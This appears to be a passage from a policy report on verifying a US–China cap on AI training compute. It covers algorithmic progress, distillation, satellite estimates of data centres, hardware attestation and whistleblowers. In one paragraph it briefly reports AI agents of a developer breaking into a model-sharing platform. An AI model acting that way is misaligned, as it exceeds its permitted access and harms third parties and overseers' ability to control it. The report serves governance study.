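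Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that the fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier run, wherever they put it. A secret project would still need a great many chips, each of its sites would be large, and connecting them would take visible construction work.

Their argument is strongest for a government watching its own companies, because it can demand purchase records and data from cloud providers. A rival government can't do this unless an agreement allows it. Splitting a run across sites therefore makes it much harder to detect for an observer looking for a single enormous building, but only slightly harder for one who tracks chips. Splitting also makes a cap harder to check at declared sites, because inspectors have to add up the work across sites to see whether the total exceeds the limit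 when no single site does.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, needs fewer exchanges between chips than the earlier stage of training on text. As reinforcement learning becomes a larger part of development, companies may have less need for very large sites and heavy fibre links, according to Transformer.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A finished model is the hardest of the three to observe because it is a computer file that its developer can use internally without announcing it.

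The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they offer the public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the project's plan, supports this proposal. Without such a limit, a developer could keep its strongest models for its own staff. A company may hold a model back because it is dangerous or because it wants an advantage, and a foreign government cannot tell which from the lack of a release alone.

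US officials can learn of a new model before Chinese officials do. According to Mint Research (2026), Anthropic briefed senior officials from several US agencies on its Mythos model before 7 April 2026, when it announced a project to use the model for cyber defence. Chinese officials relying on public information would have learned of the model only when Anthropic made that announcement.

The delay affects estimates of how much time each country has to respond, because that time depends on the gap between the two countries' models. The average Chinese lag of seven months comes from comparing released models. The true gap is wider than that if American companies now wait longer before release, though it could be narrower if Chinese companies are also holding models back. Neither government can therefore work out how long it has to respond from public releases alone.

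Better information about unreleased models might not settle whether they are dangerous. The critique of *AI 2040* contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other would see it. The equivalent warning for AI would be agreement among experts who are known for disagreeing. The critique concludes that threats of retaliation work less well without a clear signal, and that leaders would suspect each other of using AI danger as a pretext.

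### Who has defected when a company breaks the rule

The repeated game treats each country as one player, but American frontier models belong to private companies. Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington had ordered a breach or knew nothing about it.

The relationship between the US government and Anthropic would be hard to interpret from abroad. In early March 2026 the Pentagon finalised its designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Yet the briefings on Mythos went ahead, and on 17 April the company's chief executive and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration", Mint Research recounts. A Chinese analyst could treat these events as equally good evidence that Anthropic works for the state or that the state does not control it.

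An agreement could avoid the problem by holding each government responsible for every large run on its territory, whether or not it knew about the run. That would stop a government from using companies to cheat on its behalf and give it a reason to watch them closely. But it would mean punishing governments for breaches they had tried to prevent, which does the same harm as a false alarm.

It would also require powers that Washington may not yet have. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the scope of the outside investigation and had failed to preserve about a tenth of the logs of the agents' activity, and it calls for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that Congress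 protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents and disclose how they manage the risks of automating AI research. The proposals are meant for domestic oversight, but they would also help with reciprocity, because a government must be able to inspect its own companies before it can assure a rival that they are complying.

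## Algorithmic progress and capability gains that cannot be traced

Even a complete count of a rival's chips would not show what its models can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, and developers can improve a model after training or copy from someone else's. A government that sees a sudden gain in a rival's capabilities therefore has to work out what caused the gain before calling it a defection.

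### Why a fixed cap permits more each year

Effective compute combines the size of a training run with the quality of the methods:

effective compute = physical training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Efficiency is 1 for the methods of some starting date. If later methods reach the same capability with an eighth of the compute, efficiency has risen to 8.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and co-authors estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate it halves three times in 24 months:

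10²⁶ × (1/2)³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Suppose two governments cap every run at 10²⁶ FLOP to hold models at today's level. Two years later, a developer could reach that level with an eighth of the permitted compute. A developer that used the whole allowance would have an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and would still comply with the cap.

The governments could lower the cap as methods improve. After four years at the same rate, the cap would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would have to watch many more groups of chips, each much smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a large amount of compute from the start.

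How much algorithmic progress helps a country that cheats depends on the country's goal. A country that wants to get ahead of a compliant rival with the same methods still needs more physical compute than the cap allows. But the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, such as one that makes cyberattacks much easier, falls every year. Counting chips is therefore a more lasting defence against a secret lead than against a secret dangerous model.

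### How fast methods improve

Three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are similar, but they don't all measure the same thing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of eight months from Ho's group, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The last estimate is based on the price of running models, adjusted for competition and cheaper hardware, rather than the compute needed to train them.

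Newer estimates of how fast training efficiency improves are much further apart. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers only how efficiently a developer can reach a level that others have already reached, and its estimate depends on subjective weights. At the low end, Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a gain of 1.57-fold a year, measured in small experiments on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

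The table applies each rate to a run that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column assumes 90 days of training and the chip performance used in the earlier example of a declared site. Under these assumptions, the original run would have needed about 32,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Compute needed after 24 months, in FLOP | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 13,000 |
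| Ho and co-authors | 2.8× | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10²² | 9 |

The bottom row deserves little weight, but even the difference between the middle two rows matters. If negotiators lowered the cap by a factor of 2.8 each year and the true rate was a factor of 10, the cap would be more than 12 times too high after two years.

The estimates differ so much because developers often keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, soon become too easy. Epoch AI shows how misleading a trend based on a few models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold efficiency gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

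### Whether a small secret project benefits as much

Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with and without various innovations. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in training efficiency at small scale, whereas Ho's group had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

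They attribute most of the difference to two changes. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older neural network design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets, the first gave a 352-fold gain and the second a 3.7-fold gain, and all other innovations together gave 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period might have been only twentyfold.

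If this is right, a small secret project gains less from better methods than a large open one. It would also have more trouble discovering new methods, because an innovation that pays off only at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress itself, which would make a cap last longer than the table suggests.

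However, the "small" 2023 budget in their calculation is only 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which about four H100-equivalents could perform in 90 days. The secret project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. Dependence on scale might stop someone with a few smuggled servers, but it would not stop a state project of that size from reaching a dangerous level. It would mainly make it harder for the project to overtake open projects with 200 times as much compute.

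The evidence is also limited. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude beyond that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated progress from models that match earlier ones with less compute, but it had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale.

Data may matter more than algorithms, and it may favour small projects. Patel and Han combined published training recipes from different years with public data sets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models most, since large models have the capacity to learn from poor data too. An improved data set is also a collection of files, so a secret project could copy it without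 satellites detecting anything.

### Gains after training

Developers can greatly improve a model after pretraining. They can train it to reason at length before it answers, let it use more compute on each question, or connect it to tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute. In a separate entry, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares that gain to the gain from the transformer.

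The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to how capable the model will be. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. A rival that measured both runs perfectly might have expected GPT-5 to be weaker.

An agreement could count reinforcement learning towards the cap, but it could hardly count every calculation a finished model makes for its users. Longer reasoning needs more chips when the model is running, but from outside those chips look like chips serving customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats this extra computing during use as a source of progress separate from larger training runs, which have grown about fivefold a year.

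### AI that speeds up AI research

Better methods may also arrive faster because AI systems help to find them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to measure this. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

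METR's main measurement was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration but called this guess substantially uncertain. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

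METR measured capability rather than efficiency, so its figure does not convert directly into a halving time. But if algorithmic progress also doubled in speed, so that compute requirements halved every four months instead of every eight, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years rather than 1.25 × 10²⁵.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how hard it is to trace a gain to its cause. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. A foreign intelligence service would have far less evidence than METR had.

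### Five explanations for one surprising model

When a rival releases a model much better than expected, there are at least five possible explanations, and only one of them would be an outright violation of a cap on training compute.

| Source of the gain | Does it breach a cap on training compute? | Where evidence might be |
|---|---|---|
| Secret run above the cap | Yes | Chips, power supply, usage records, staff |
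| New method | No | Publications, or only in a few researchers' heads |
| Smuggled chips | Not unless they perform a run above the cap | Sellers' and shippers' records |
| Distillation, or training on another model's outputs | Usually not | Access logs of the company whose model was copied |
| Stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No, since the thief need not train anything | Traces of the break-in |

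Some of these acts break other rules, such as export controls, a company's terms of service or laws against theft. A government may have good reason to respond to them, but if it responds by abandoning the cap, it punishes a rival that has complied with it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, group the possible causes differently. They separate what China achieves with its own computing, talent and data from what it derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. That division helps to predict how far China would get if American companies slowed down. It does not show whether China has broken an agreement, because a secret run could use entirely Chinese chips and methods.

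Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little a surprising model may reveal. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that China is secretly exceeding a cap. A Chinese company then releases a surprisingly good model. The analysts judge that such a surprise has a 60 per cent chance of happening in a year if China is cheating and a 50 per cent chance if it is complying. The probability of cheating becomes

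(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.06 / 0.51 = 11.8%.

The release raises the probability of defection by less than two percentage points. If an innocent developer had only a 5 per cent chance of such a surprise, the same release would raise the probability of defection to 57 per cent. Fast and unpredictable progress makes innocent surprises common, so a surprising release is nearly useless as evidence of defection.

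A surprising release could even be evidence against cheating. A government with a secret model might not release it, and might tell its companies not to attract attention. If the chance of a surprising release under cheating were 40 per cent instead of 60, the release would lower the probability of cheating to 8 per cent.

Physical evidence can be much stronger. Suppose the analysts also find an undeclared data centre, and that such a find is 30 times as likely if China is cheating as if it is not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the probability rises from 11.8 to 80 per cent, compared with 77 per cent from the data centre alone.

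Surprising releases also could not serve as a trigger for permanent punishment in the repeated game, because with a false-alarm rate of 50 per cent, the earlier condition requires an alarm rate under defection of more than 100 per cent, however patient the players are.

### What DeepSeek-R1 did and did not reveal

DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known case of a surprising Chinese model. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 with its weights and a description of its training. On many reasoning tests, it performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether leading models needed so many chips.

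The figure that caused the most surprise was $5.6 million. It came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the base model from which it made R1, and it was the notional rental cost of V3's final training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It left out earlier research, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Outsiders could check whether the number was plausible, because training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text:

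6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. This estimate and the $5.6 million figure could both be true, because a company can own many chips and use few of them for its final training run, but some readers treated the estimate as proof that the figure was false.

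In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature*. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into a reasoning model cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of V3's final training run, and used 512 H800 chips. It also acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100 chips, an older Nvidia type, and had used them in preparatory experiments.

The paper also addressed distillation. In January OpenAI had said it had evidence that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not done so deliberately, but that the web pages in V3's training data included text that OpenAI's models had written. No one can tell from the published weights how much that text contributed, or whether DeepSeek's account is complete.

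Epoch AI finds R1 less mysterious than it first seemed. If methods improve several-fold a year, a competent follower should be able to approach a leading model's performance within months using less compute, especially if it also relies heavily on distillation.

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025 would have been 30 times the compute used in V3's final training run. R1 shocked American observers, but on the available evidence it would not have breached such a cap. If the American government had treated R1 as proof of a secret run above the cap, it would probably have ended an agreement that China was keeping.

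### The distillation allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of working to "illicitly extract" results from its Claude models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's allegation that the three had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* put the number of accounts at about 24,000.

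Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the alleged exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. These counts do not measure how much each company learned from the exchanges, but it would be a mistake to explain DeepSeek's progress with the total for all three.

None of the companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published its account. DeepSeek's denial in *Nature* concerned OpenAI's models and an earlier period, so it does not answer Anthropic's charge. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations within a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but Anthropic accuses these companies of using false accounts to distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms.

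Distillation can save a great deal of compute. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with only 3 per cent of the compute. The saving is this large partly because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the original model. If a treaty used the same accounting, a developer could stay far below a cap by distilling a model that someone else had trained with much more compute. Counting the original model's compute would prevent this, but inspectors would then need to know which models a developer had distilled.

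Distillation through a commercial service leaves records with the company whose model is copied. Anthropic could see accounts and requests, whereas no American company could see inside a Chinese laboratory that had found a better algorithm. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the Chinese government cannot check Anthropic's logs. Chinese officials may therefore regard the evidence as a commercial complaint, even if it convinces American officials.

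The size of a gain also helps with attribution, because a follower has less left to copy as it nears the leader. Distillation could explain much of the progress of a Chinese model that approached the American frontier, but a Chinese model that clearly passed every American model, including unreleased ones, would need another explanation, such as a new method or a very large training run.

### How far apart the two countries' models are

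Whether a new model surprises analysts depends on how capable they thought the rival was, and estimates of the gap between rivals vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it appeared to match American systems that were only two months old.

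CAISI has a national interest in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance and included some non-public ones. DeepSeek could have chosen tests that suited its model, and developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, so eight months is probably the better estimate of that model's general capability.

The gap can be wider in particular skills. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In another test of 41 tasks, it never gained full control of a target program, while the best models did so in an average of 20. A government worried about cyberattacks would learn little about these differences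 from a general score.

Other measures suggest that Chinese and American models are nearly equal. Stanford estimates the gap at 2.7 per cent, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such gaps also shrink when a test becomes easy enough for all the leading models to score well.

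Lags measured in months or days also need careful interpretation. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many leading open models are Chinese, but this comparison is between open and closed models, not between countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December.

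The same model looks much weaker in another comparison from that week. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Kimi was the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 12th place, but it had ranked fourth on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more private questions. An analyst who followed only the rankings would have seen China suddenly fall back, although the model had not changed.

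## Which observable signs could stand in for capability

Rankings can change when no model has, and a surprising release often has an innocent cause. A government deciding whether to continue its own restraint therefore needs other evidence. It can look for observable proxies, things it can see that stand in, imperfectly, for a rival's capability or compliance. Four tests help to judge a proxy:

- how closely it tracks capability;
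- how early it appears, compared with the time left to respond;
- how much it would cost the rival to fake, either by hiding the sign or by producing a misleading one;
- whether an observer can see it without the rival's consent.

Few signs do well on all four criteria. A new data centre is visible from orbit long before any model is trained there, but it reveals little about how capable the model will be. Training records reveal much more, but only the developer has them.

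### Chip production and stocks

Chips are the earliest physical sign, because a country must make or buy them before it can train anything. Observers can check estimates of chip production against the supply of parts. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory next to an AI processor, currently limits how many chips the Chinese company Huawei can make. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of HBM, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. An American analyst could therefore badly misjudge smuggling and still correctly identify which country was producing more computing power.

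Chips are a looser guide to the quality of a country's best model. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States would keep far more computing power. American tests in 2026 still found Chinese models about eight months behind, a small gap compared with the difference in chips. A country's total stock of chips has more effect on how many users it can serve and how many experiments it can run at once.

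Because a chip count does not show how the chips are used, ChinaTalk calls for something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from orbit

Satellite images have provided some of the most detailed public evidence on AI hardware. Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then studies images, permits and company documents. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

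Cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating capacity, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and apply a statistical model built from the specifications of hundreds of products. Two formulas turn the result into a number of chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

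number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The overheads allow for heat from other sources, such as lighting, and for the electricity that other parts of the servers use. Epoch AI usually does not know which chips a building contains, so it infers the chip type from what the owner had recently bought.

At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

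Most estimates are less exact. The model's results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of other figures, where Epoch AI had them. That range probably understates the model's error, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same figures. Their further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

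Coverage of AI data centers has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent.

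More than half of the world's AI compute is therefore probably missing from the database, though most of the missing compute is not deliberately hidden. Sites below 100 megawatts attract less attention, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Most of the sites covered are in the United States, so American officials interested in China would need the method to work where it has been used least.

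Capacity also differs from use. Epoch AI notes that average power consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site could move from the bottom to the top of that range, doing about a third more computing, without looking unusual even to an observer who could measure its electricity use.

### What images revealed about Huawei's Horinger campus

The best public example from China is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Cottier and Bye (2026) examined for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two zones have enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

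Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were operating. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured "ghosts" around the fans indicate that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to open by December.

They estimated that the three working buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

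Despite the wide interval, Horinger could breach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on training compute within three months on any of these estimates. If the whole site worked on one training run, under the assumptions used earlier for a declared site, it would pass the cap in about 36 days on the central estimate, 80 days on the lowest and 20 on the highest. The images give no indication of whether it is breaching the cap.

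They also support only part of the estimate. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplied the buildings' capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger area, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were installed. If Huawei had installed smuggled Nvidia chips, which are more efficient, the buildings could look the same from above and the estimate would be too low.

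Ownership can be equally unclear. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but describes the chips there as only "possibly" belonging to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. This uncertainty would make it hard to tell which developer had broken a limit.

Construction is an early sign of a new site, but it shortens the detection delay only if someone recognises it early. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first AI building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. Cottier and Bye's analysis appeared in November 2026, another 17 months later, though an intelligence agency may have understood the site much sooner.

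### Checking announcements against images

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, compares official information with images of two sites. The first is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before supports this.

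On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seemed to be only nearing completion in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The planned opening also slipped from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase. A rival that relied on Khazna's announcements would have expected the computing power more than a year too soon and might have responded to a threat that did not yet exist.

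The second site is xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within the 15 that local authorities had by then approved permanently. Overhead images thus let outsiders find a breach of a numerical limit and later confirm that the company had corrected it. However, turbines stand outdoors and are easy to count, unlike the calculations in a training run. The photographs that exposed the breach also came from an aeroplane, which no foreign group could fly over a Chinese site without permission.

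FAS concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and poorly suited to finding data centres in unknown locations. They cannot show chips, racks or indoor cooling equipment, although images taken during construction sometimes reveal where the racks will go. Thermal images might help show activity. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, but FAS leaves testing it on data centres to future research.

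Images also cannot confirm what a site is for. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. That would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's figures for the same chip at Horinger. The sources say DeepSeek will use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them. They disclosed the installation's size and intended use before it existed, which no satellite could have done, but an outside observer would struggle to check the intended use later.

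### Declarations and the six layers of verification

Knowing what happens inside a data centre generally requires its owner's cooperation. In a cooperative system, each country would declare its large groups of chips and what it used them for, and the other would check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four questions:

- Did the chips really do the work that their owner declared?
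- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres also do undeclared work?
- Are there any undeclared data centres?

A country that wants to cheat has to evade the checks on only one of these questions, and it will choose the one with the weakest checks. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching undeclared work at known sites and a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. A rational cheat would build the hidden site, so the overall chance of detection would be about 40 per cent, and better inspections at known sites would not raise it.

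Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would address all four questions, so that one could compensate if another failed.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | State of the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data that a chip used | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Mostly research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
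| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to compare with declared work | Power meters exist; reliable analysis does not |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Established in other industries |
| Interviews | Admissions, or contradictions between employees | Established in other inspections |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources, hacked files | Already in use |

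The first layer relies on hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographic certificate of what it ran. An inspector could then confirm that a model came from the declared code and data without seeing either. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have made or announced chips with some of the necessary features. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined that ran safety tests on a model while keeping sensitive information confidential.

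That pilot did not involve a hostile government with physical control of the chips. Baker and colleagues point to a poor security record in this area, including a certified Intel security module that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020. Designers often cannot fix hardware flaws after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world now has far more than 4 million AI chips.

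The second and third layers avoid relying on the chips by adding separate devices that both countries have examined. Inspectors could also audit training records by repeating randomly chosen parts of a run on trusted computers and checking whether the results roughly match. A developer might forge records that pass this test, so researchers are still looking for others that would catch the forgery.

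Sensors would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done. Their main weakness is imprecision. At the declared site described earlier, which has a million H100-equivalents, a 10 per cent error would be enough to hide a run three times the cap.

Counting chips can help inspectors detect undeclared sites. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to the scrapyard, checking where each one was and who owned it. This would be simpler for new chips than for the millions already sold, whose history inspectors would have to reconstruct.

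Inspections also put the developer's secrets at risk. Software could protect them by returning only a yes or no answer, but a fixed test may miss a trick that nobody foresaw. Human auditors can adapt their tests, but they also learn secrets. Baker and colleagues cite a 2025 Oxford report by Ben Harack and co-authors, which suggests that volunteers could do this work in physical isolation. AI auditors could also do it and have their memory erased afterwards, if they become reliable enough and both governments trust them.

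The research has received little money. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for related hardware. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to depend mainly on the last three layers.

All six layers are also limited by scale, because Baker and colleagues designed them for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. On the faster estimates of algorithmic progress, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train could take far less within two years. The layers are therefore better suited to monitoring frontier development than to keeping an old capability out of reach indefinitely.

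### Employees who know

Whistleblowers can reveal what no outside measurement can, such as the purpose of a training run or an order to falsify records. Developing a frontier model also involves many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including others such as data centre builders.

Stigler's formula for secret discounts shows why the number matters. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

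1 − 0.995²⁸⁷ = 76 per cent.

With only 20 people, the chance would be 10 per cent. A state could reduce it further by choosing those 20 for their loyalty and keeping them under surveillance. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, though somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

Most people in an authoritarian state may be too afraid to contact foreign inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest making contact routine. Each country would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control, and all visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower from the visit. The employees would read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were accurate. This would help people who know only a small part of a project, because they could notice a false declaration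 without knowing the reason for it.

Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A Chinese engineer who reported a state project would probably need asylum as well as money. Baker and colleagues list asylum as a possible incentive but doubt that any incentive would overcome a determined effort to limit who knows about a project and keep them loyal.

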